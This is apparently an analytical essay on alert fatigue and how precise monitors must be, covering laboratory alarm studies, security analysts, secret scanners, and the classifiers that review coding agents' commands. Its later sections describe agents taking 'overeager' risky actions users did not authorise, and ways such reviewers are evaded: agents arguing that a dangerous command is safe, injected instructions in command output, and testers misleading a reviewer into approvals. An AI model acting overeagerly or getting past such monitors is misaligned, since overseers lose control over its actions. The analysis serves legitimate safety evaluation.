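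The alarm's urgency also had a modest effect. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task both changed how often, how fast and how accurately the students responded. People might therefore pay somewhat more attention to an alert that a scanner labels "critical". But they presumably also learn how reliable the label is, and Mishra's scanner gave it to six alerts on a documentation placeholder.

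*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found a weaker effect in a slower task. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. When the aid gave nine extra false alarms, so that 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were wrong, participants followed its advice less often. In PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers describe the effect as significant but moderate in size.

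If the 18 correct recommendations stayed the same, the usual version gave 29 false ones out of 47, so precision fell only from 38% to 32%. A moderate effect from such a small change is notable. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly improve people's decisions, but telling them the probability of freezing did. A scanner could similarly show how likely each alert is to be correct, as long as its estimates are accurate.

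### When people can check the alarm

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested what people do when they can check an alarm for themselves. Thirty-two students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, working out its value, and pressing a key if the value left a safe range, which counted as a system failure.

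The students were in four groups. One had no help, and the other three had an automatic aid that spoke when it detected a failure. The aid was either always right or right in only 60% of the trials. One of the unreliable aids made only false alarms, and the other made only misses. The researchers told each group which kind of error to expect. Each student did 80 trials, half of them with a failure:

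| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | None | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | None | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Precision | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| True alarms that students agreed with | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| False alarms that students agreed with | – | – | 35% | – |
| Time to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

(The time for the group with no aid comes from the corresponding trials, without an alarm.)

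The false alarms rarely made students ignore true ones. Students still agreed with 93% of true alarms, compared with 96% when the aid was perfect. But they took four times as long to respond, and longer than the group with no aid. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge before they answered.

The checking didn't work very well, because the students also accepted about a third of the false alarms. In the 40 trials without a failure, this group reported about 12 failures, while the group with the perfect aid reported about three. So the false alarms reduced accuracy mainly by causing false reports, and they caused few extra misses.

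Students in the false-alarm group also did much worse at the other task, controlling the ball, even in trials where the aid stayed silent, and its silence was always correct. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect one. (The paper has probably swapped the last two figures, because it says the perfect aid may have improved tracking.) The students apparently kept looking at the gauge when they had no reason to.

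This experiment supports the second premise if "respond less" includes responding more slowly, but it gives little support to the third. The extra 1.3 seconds could be serious in a cockpit, but not for someone who has to replace a leaked key. The conditions were also unusually favourable. Failures were common, the alarms were right more than half the time, the students were told after every trial whether they were right, and the researchers paid bonuses for good performance. Someone who has closed 50 false secret alerts in a row may check the next one less carefully.

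Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. That conclusion doesn't apply to secret scanners. The students had only one gauge to watch, so they could catch 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but no programmer can read a million strings to find the secrets that a scanner has missed.

### The 70% estimate

In *Is There a Magic Number 7 (to the Minus 1)?*, Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 such studies. They plotted people's performance against the aid's reliability and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. The results above fit this estimate, since people using the 60% reliable aid with false alarms were slower and less accurate than people without help.

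In these studies, reliability usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent. For a detector of rare events, this is very different from precision. The sensitive scanner above finds 90 of 100 secrets and correctly passes over 998,900 of the 999,900 harmless strings:

```
reliability   (90 + 998,900) / 1,000,000  =  99.9%
precision     90 / (90 + 1,000)           =  8%
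```

This scanner is far above 70% by the reliability standard but far below it in precision, so the review provides no basis for saying that a secret scanner needs 70% precision.

Below the 70% mark, harm can also come from relying on alarms too much. Wickens and Colcombe point out in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable even when they would do better without it. This is closer to answering alarms without thought than to ignoring them.

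Their own experiments give a reason to accept some false alarms. Student pilots did a task like steering an aircraft while an alert system helped them watch for other planes on a collision course. As the system produced more false alarms, the pilots followed its alerts less but steered better. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved performance overall, and the researchers conclude that systems that miss too much are harmful. Dixon and colleagues, in contrast, found that false alarms hurt both tasks. Their system produced false alarms but no misses, and their gauge was deliberately hard to read, so each false alarm took more effort to check.

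Secret alerts also vary in how hard they are to check. `your_gemini_api_key_here` is obviously a placeholder, but finding out whether a 32-character string is a key or a build number may require searching the project or asking a colleague. The same number of false alerts could therefore do much more damage in a project where they are hard to check.

### Security analysts

Analysts in security operations centers (SOCs), the teams that watch an organization's networks for attacks, deal with alerts all day for years, far longer than the hour or so that laboratory studies last.

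For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21. The practitioners confirmed that their tools produce many false positives, which they have to check by hand. But most of what they called false positives had what the researchers call a "benign trigger", meaning the tool correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the cause was legitimate, such as an administrator running an unusual program. A test-mode key is similar, because the scanner correctly finds a credential but nobody needs to act. The 99% in the title comes from what practitioners said, and the researchers did not count alerts.

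Conklin and colleagues call it rational for analysts to ignore a type of alert that normal local activity usually explains, but catastrophic when a rare alert of that type is real. The third premise is most plausible in this form, where people stop responding to the kinds of alert they have learned are usually harmless, rather than to all alerts. They then also ignore a real attack that raises one of those alerts.

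In their survey, Ndichu and colleagues write that false alarms lead analysts to create rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skim by severity, and rely too much on the tool's severity scores. An attacker who knows this can try to trigger only the kinds of alerts that nobody reads. The survey also proposes three measures of alert fatigue: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label as malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Its evidence for the fall in accuracy is mostly what analysts said about their own work.

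Lack of time may explain many ignored alerts. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells attack detection, in which teams reported receiving an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They couldn't deal with 67% of these alerts and considered 83% to be false positives. By these figures, a team handles about 1,480 alerts a day and receives about 760 correct ones. It has time for every correct alert, but only if it can pick them out before investigating. If it picks alerts at random, about two-thirds of the correct ones go unanswered, even if the analysts trust the tool and never get tired.

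Interview studies disagree about whether false positives are a serious problem. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed analysts and their managers and concluded that false positives had no significant effect on how their centers operated, as *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) notes. The two studies may have reached different kinds of center. Analysts who can dismiss a false alert in seconds might find it annoying but harmless. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts disagreed about problems at their own centers, so the answer may depend on whom the researchers asked. Neither study planted real attacks among the alerts to see how many the analysts missed, and settling the third premise would require a test like that.

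### Static analysis

Developers of static analysis tools have long worried about false positives. These tools search code for bugs without running it and are closely related to secret scanners.

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) describe their experience of selling Coverity, a bug-finding tool. Customers started to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false, and the company aimed to stay below 20% for its established checks. They also describe a vicious circle. A customer who distrusts the tool sees a report of a complicated bug, doesn't understand it, and labels it a false positive. The customer then trusts the tool even less and is quicker to dismiss the next report.

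This would explain why people respond less to true alerts as well as false ones. True reports are most likely to be ignored when they take effort to understand. Someone who expects a false alarm is more likely to ignore a report of the secret `otter-Tram-62` than one of a key that starts with `sk_live_`, because `otter-Tram-62` doesn't look like a credential to them.

Google uses a broader definition of a false positive. In *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues count a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that the developer doesn't understand or doesn't care about. For checks shown during code review, Google allows an effective false positive rate of at most 10%, and it can switch off a check that exceeds this limit.

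The 10%, 20% and 30% limits come from long experience with many developers, not experiments. Neither company compared similar teams using the same tool at different levels of precision. Google's limit also can't show that false warnings cause developers to ignore correct ones, because its definition counts false warnings and ignored correct warnings together.

### Hospital alarms

The most direct field measurements come from hospitals. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85% to 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid, and other research in which intensive care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day.

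Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' condition, about 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had experienced in the previous two hours, the more slowly the nurse responded to the next one.

This is weaker evidence that false alarms slow the response to true events than Conklin and colleagues suggest. Since so few of the alarms needed action, most of the slow responses were probably to alarms that could safely wait. Nurses may also have had more work during hours with many alarms, and busy nurses take longer to reach a bedside regardless of what they think of the alarms. Still, these were professionals with real patients, and their response changed within a single shift.

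### Why developers bypass secret scanners

The main objection to this argument is that people also ignore security warnings for reasons other than false alarms. Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Why Secret Detection Tools Are Not Enough* by studying a software company whose scanner warned developers when they were about to add a secret to shared code. Developers could bypass the warning, and the researchers analysed records of the tool's use and surveyed developers who had done so.

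Developers classified 50% of the warnings as false positives. They also gave these reasons for bypassing warnings:

- They were short of time.
- The project was not going to customers.
- Removing the secret completely was technically difficult.
- The code already depended on older shortcuts that they would have to fix first.
- They thought that adding the secret carried little risk.

The developers' own account implies that some of them would have bypassed even a scanner with no false positives, because better detection doesn't give anyone more time or make an old program easier to change. This fits GitGuardian's finding that most of the secrets it confirmed in 2022 still worked in 2026.

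The study doesn't show that false positives are harmless, though. Developers at this company judged half of the warnings to be wrong, a higher share than Coverity's customers tolerated. Seeing wrong warnings often may have made developers quicker to decide that a correct one was low-risk. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare this scanner with a more precise one in similar teams.

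The reasons also overlap. A developer who bypasses a warning about a project that will never ship could call it a correct alert with little risk or an alert that needs no action. Under the strictest definition, where an alert is correct only if someone must act on it now, many of the "other" reasons would count as false positives. Some of the reported false positives may also be excuses. GitHub asks people who bypass its push protection to say whether the secret is used in tests, is a false positive, or will be fixed later, and someone in a hurry can choose any of these.

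### Too many wrong alerts, or too many alerts?

A monitor with low precision usually interrupts people more often, so either could cause fatigue. Most of these studies can't separate the two effects. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms and the perfect-aid group heard 40. The researchers acknowledge that the extra interruptions might explain why the other task suffered, and they suggest a test with the same number of interruptions in each group. In the road-salting study, the extra false alarms lowered precision and increased the number of recommendations from about 47 to 56.

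The clearest evidence that precision affects how often people respond comes from Bliss and colleagues. The response rates of students in their study followed the share of alarms that were true, at 25%, 50% and 75%. Tiredness from interruptions alone would not explain why the rates matched these percentages.

The hospital study suggests that the number of alarms, rather than their precision, slows people's responses. On the ordinary ward, nearly every alarm needed no action, so precision could hardly vary, but nurses still responded more slowly after more alarms. Low precision also can't explain why the SANS contributor turned off alert emails that were all correct, though that is only one person.

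Both causes probably contribute, and they sometimes call for opposite remedies. In the earlier example of 50 alerts on one copied live key and 50 on harmless strings, merging the copies into one alert would cut the total from 100 alerts to 51 but lower precision from 50% to 2%. If interruptions wear people out, this is a clear improvement. If people match their response rate to the share of alerts that are correct, they will probably skip the only alert about the live key, whereas before the merge they would almost certainly have answered at least one of the 50 alerts about it.

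## Approval prompts and automatic reviewers on coding agents

An approval prompt is also an alert, because it warns the user that a command the coding agent proposes might do harm. The command is nearly always harmless. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how people respond to these prompts and how often an AI model makes mistakes when it answers in their place.

### An alert on nearly every command

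In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. During the search for the missing invoices, the prompts might look like this:

```
Allow?   python scripts/count_invoices.py
Allow?   pytest tests/test_billing.py
Allow?   git commit -m "Restore undated invoices"
Allow?   git push --force origin main
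```

The last command can overwrite work that the programmer's colleagues have already shared. The other three are routine, but all four prompts look alike.

Nobody has published the share of such commands that are dangerous. If it were 1 in 1,000, a prompt for every command would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.1%.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They approve only 61% of plans, the outlines that the agent can present before it starts work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Two earlier Anthropic posts, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *How we contain Claude across products*, put the approval rate at 93%. The mix of users and commands may have changed since then, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

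A high approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully people review commands. If 10 commands in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. Real users refuse about 300 in 10,000, so most of the commands they refuse would be harmless, perhaps ones they didn't want. The figure for plans shows that people read plans, but people also commonly reject a plan to ask for changes. Researchers would have to show people dangerous commands to find out whether they notice them.

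### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. 36% said this about using the internet or connected tools, and 21% about reading secrets or other sensitive files.

Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

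Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

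These habits are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Approving a test run without close review may also be sensible.

### Turning the prompts off

Many people avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic reports these figures for Claude Code, from before it changed the default setting in August 2026:

- 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
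- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.
- 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.

The 62% combines two very different choices. One user may have turned off nearly every check, while another may have permanently approved a single test command, using the button that also saved passwords in settings files. The 25% is therefore better evidence that people switch the monitor off.

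The rules that people write can be almost as permissive. Many allow any command that starts with `python`. Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing every command, because an agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of the company's own users had the same rule.

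Some of these users are probably tired of prompts, and others may have decided the risk is small. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines and shouldn't count as evidence of what people want. A tool that learned from a tired user's approvals would keep repeating that user's careless decisions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for an informed decision, and some reports had both problems. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user can't judge it without opening the script. Because the study started from reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval leads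 to problems.

People who turn off the prompts may still watch the agent. Anthropic reports that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This supervision works only if the user notices a problem before the damage is done.

### One dangerous command in each session

For the most direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

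Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The other entries in this table follow from the overlaps that Anthropic reports:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
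| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers also did worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

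### Was it the false alarms?

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alert fatigue, but the study did not vary precision independently of session length. Every tester saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones, so a longer session had more unnecessary prompts, more interruptions and more hours of work. Any of these could have reduced attention, as could growing trust in an agent that had done nothing wrong.

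The testers who saw the dangerous command late may also have differed from those who saw it early, since someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one. Random timing would reduce this problem, but the announcement doesn't describe how the timing was chosen.

Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from earlier work, misunderstood the command, or seen no reason to refuse it.

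That last possibility matters because the testers were not working on their own projects, and a tester loses nothing if a command deletes files in a practice environment. People would probably be more careful with their own company's database. But knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify a change to its own product. The announcement doesn't include a list of the dangerous commands. It also omits how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier would have refused, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

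Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. Even if developers refused such commands four times as often on their own projects as the testers did, they would refuse only about 54% of them, well below 89%. The study is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands, but weak evidence that earlier false alarms are the reason.

### A small test with more precise prompts

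One independent experiment did vary how many of the prompts were necessary. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software each supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a trip. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

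One group got a prompt for every action. For another, an AI model let eight of the requested actions through and asked about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The precision of the prompts in the next table is calculated from the study's counts:

| Who chose the prompts | Prompts per person | Precision of the prompts | Unrequested actions refused, of those that raised a prompt |
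|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action raised one | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| An AI model | 10 | 70% | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 33% |

The group with the AI model refused slightly fewer prompts than the group that saw every action, though the gap is small and could be chance. If people simply matched their response to the share of prompts that were necessary, the group with the AI model should have refused the most. The experiment gives no sign that better precision helped.

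The third group isn't directly comparable, because its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions.

This online test took about 11 minutes on average and put no real money or data at risk. Even its least precise prompts were necessary 39% of the time, probably far more often than a coding agent's prompts are. Fatigue that takes 50 prompts to develop wouldn't have appeared in the test.

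The participants did consider what each action was. When every action raised a prompt, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post saying they were travelling. The prompts described each action in plain language, which may have helped participants judge it.

### How the two-stage classifier works

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an AI model's decision. Anthropic described the design in March 2026:

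1. Claude Code allows some routine actions, such as reading a file, under fixed rules.
2. For an action that needs review, the model gives a one-word decision to block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the decision is to block, the model examines the same information again, this time reasoning through the case before it decides.
4. If the second decision is also to block, the action doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.

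Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one runs only on the few that don't.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. An agent could argue that a dangerous command is safe, and output from a web page could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and output, the classifier did worse on real examples. When it saw only the actions, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

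### Fewer wrong blocks, more misses

Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions: 10,000 from its own employees' everyday work; 52 from real cases in which the agent was "overeager", meaning that it did something risky the user hadn't authorised; and 1,000 invented attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Wrong blocks, everyday work | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, invented data leaks |
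|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

To see what this does to precision, assume again that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous:

```
                   quick check alone         both checks

correct blocks     10 × 0.934    =  9.3      10 × 0.83     =  8.3
wrong blocks       9,990 × 0.085 =  849      9,990 × 0.004 =  40

precision          9.3 / 858     =  1%       8.3 / 48      =  17%
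```

The slower check removes about 809 wrong blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. Even so, about five of every six remaining blocks would be wrong. Precision would be 2% if 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, and 68% if 100 in 10,000 were.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.) The 52 cases also include only overeager actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. Actions that nobody noticed are missing, and these may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

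In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. This kind of error should be more common when instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026), an independent stress test, found much higher error rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which differ from everyday work.

Anthropic measured the false positive rate on its own staff's work, which may be unusual. It also doesn't describe how it confirmed that the 10,000 actions were harmless. If a few were dangerous, some of the roughly 40 blocks counted as false positives may have been correct.

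A count of blocks can't show that a classifier is useful. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic, reports that one team at the software company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions to review has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, so the team could have seen the same figure if every block had been a mistake.

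### What has changed since March 2026

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack the classifier with invented cases, and then gave the classifier more information about the user's environment. It now checks, for example, whether code is going to a public or a private repository. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

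The August announcement gives no new false positive rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate the new version's precision. The 7% also can't be compared directly with the 17%, because it was measured on attacks Apollo invented, while the 17% came from 52 real overeager actions.

In August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic, it is the built-in starting mode in current versions of Claude Code for sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users can still choose another mode. The share of sessions that start with checks off may therefore have fallen well below 25%.

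Anthropic also compared the modes in real use by having an AI model rate the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That comparison may be unfair to manual approval, because people choose the mode. Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, and one Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live systems. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more work where mistakes are serious. A fair test would assign the mode at random.

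Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March, it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. Neither the tester study nor the production data measured these people separately.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It needs approval only for actions outside those limits. With Auto-review, another AI model makes that decision. Trębacz and colleagues give this example from use inside OpenAI:

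| | Actions |
|---|---|
| All actions | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Needed review | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

In manual mode, the user would have had 720 prompts to answer instead of 3.

These figures don't show how many of the seven denials were correct, so they don't give a false positive rate, but they do limit how common dangerous actions can be. In another test, Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions. If it denies the same share of dangerous actions in real use, about 8 of the 720 reviewed actions were dangerous if all seven denials were correct, and about 1 if only one was. The assumption of 10 in 10,000 used above may therefore be somewhat high, at least for OpenAI's staff.

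Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved themselves. The other 0.9% would be false positives only if the users were right to approve them, which is hard to assume because testers in one study approved 86% of dangerous commands.

This 0.9% and Anthropic's 0.4% cover different sets of actions, so they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's rate is a share of the actions that left the sandbox. The seven denials are 0.07% of all 10,000 actions in the example.

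Auto-review receives the agent's messages to the user and the output of its commands, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, whereas Anthropic's classifier receives neither. No published test has compared the two designs with the same model and actions.

Both companies accepted more misses in at least one product in return for fewer false alarms. OpenAI did so with its automatic code reviewer, reasoning that people will bypass a defence that is slow, noisy or cumbersome. This reasoning fits the figures on bypassed prompts, but it is based on experience, and OpenAI didn't measure how many people would have stopped using a noisier reviewer.

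### A test of both products against hidden instructions

The research company Trajectory Labs tested how well both products resist prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the test, which used 72 scenarios, each run ten times, on versions available in July 2026:

| | Successful attacks without the reviewer | Successful attacks with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
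| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The table shows that Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, though OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results. The table shows very little about Claude Code's classifier, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The test counted only misses, so it can't show how many harmless actions either reviewer would have blocked.

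Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to do so. Testers at OpenAI misled Auto-review into approving commands, and it isn't designed to catch an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing.

### Fewer actions that need a decision

Willison (2026), the software developer who wrote about Google's keys, objects to relying on a model for this job at all. He trusts fixed rules far more than a model's judgement, and wants agents to run in a sandbox where fixed rules limit their access to files and network connections.

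A sandbox can also reduce the number of alerts without anyone having to judge them. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% when it added one to Claude Code. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews of ordinary actions to adjust the sandbox's limits first. For example, a user can let the agent write to one extra folder or run one specific test command. A broad exception, such as one for every `python` command, would remove the same reviews but also the protection.

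## How precise an agent monitor needs to be

A monitor whose alerts are mostly false can still be worth having if a false alarm does little harm and a miss does a lot. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing the two, but the rule doesn't account for the people who have to read the alerts.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs C, a missed leak costs L, and correct decisions cost nothing. If an item has probability p of being a real leak, the expected costs are:

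```
alert          (1 − p) × C      the item may be harmless
stay silent    p × L            the item may be a real leak
```

Alerting is cheaper when the top line is smaller than the bottom one. Solving for p gives the threshold:

```
alert if   p > C / (C + L)
```

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general form of this rule, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the simpler version used here. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. In a medical example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower one, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

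For a secret scanner, suppose that cleaning up after a leaked key takes 40 hours of work, or 2,400 minutes. The costs in this table are invented:

| Cost of a false alarm | Alert if the chance of a leak exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds of waiting while an agent tries again | 0.007% |
| One minute of a programmer's time | 0.04% |
| An hour's delay for a team of ten | 20% |

The threshold applies to each alert, not to the scanner's average precision. A scanner with 8% precision may raise some alerts that are almost certainly right and many that are almost certainly wrong. Dropping only the second group would raise its precision and lose very few secrets.

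Elkan warns that it is easy to measure costs from different baselines by mistake. The last row contains this mistake if the team has to stop for an hour even when the alert is right. The stop then takes 600 minutes of the team's time whether the alert is right or wrong, and the threshold is 600/2,400, or 25%. The same correction barely changes the threshold for the one-minute check.

Elkan also points out that the loss can differ from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of that payment. Similarly, a monitor shouldn't use the same threshold for a key to a test environment as for a key to the customer database.

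The rule doesn't account for lapses in attention, as the middle row shows. At a threshold of 0.04%, a programmer might read 2,400 false alerts for each real one, spending 40 hours to save 40 hours. They break even only if they read the last alert as carefully as the first.

### Recall times response rate

An alert read by a person protects something only if the person acts on it:

```
protection = recall × response rate
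```

The response rate here has to be the share of correct alerts that people act on. Consider two hypothetical monitors:

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| Correct alerts that people act on | 10% | 90% |
| Leaks stopped | 9.5% | 72% |

The strict monitor stops more than seven times as many leaks as the sensitive one, but only because of the response rates chosen for the example. They would stop the same number if people acted on 72/95, or about 76%, of the sensitive monitor's correct alerts.

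Laboratory results differ on which monitor would stop more leaks. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, people agreed with 93% of true alarms from an aid that often raised false ones, and with 96% from a perfect aid. At those rates, the sensitive monitor would stop 88% of leaks and the strict one 77%. If people instead matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, as most of Bliss's students did, the strict monitor could easily stop more.

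The response rate also changes the cost threshold. If people act on only a fraction r of correct alerts, a correct alert saves r × L on average, and the threshold becomes C / (C + r × L). At a response rate of 10%, the threshold for a one-minute check rises from 0.04% to 0.4%. So when people respond less often, the alerts least likely to be correct are no longer worth raising.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed alarms together with the people who respond to them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports their finding that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. Improving on a person alone is easy when looking for secrets, because a person can't search a million strings unaided. It is harder when monitoring an agent's commands, because an attentive programmer might notice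 a dangerous one without help.

### Sending false positives to the agent

A false positive takes up a person's time and attention if it alerts them, makes an agent try again if it blocks an action, and does almost no harm if it is only logged. But a log entry prevents nothing until someone reads it. Whoever reads it may still have time to replace a leaked key, but can't stop a database deletion that has already happened.

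When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the block to the agent with an instruction not to work around it. According to Anthropic, a false positive usually "costs a single retry", because the agent finds another way. The user is also notified and can approve the blocked action from a list.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that users can't change these limits and that approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. The total count lasts the whole session and resets only when it reaches 20.

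If wrong blocks were independent of each other, the two false positive rates reported earlier, for both of the classifier's checks and for the quick check alone, would give these averages:

| Reason for calling the user | Checked actions at 0.4% | Checked actions at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong blocks in total | 5,000 | 235 |
| 3 wrong blocks in a row | 16 million | 1,800 |

With the slower second check, most sessions therefore run uninterrupted, but without it a long job could be interrupted several times.

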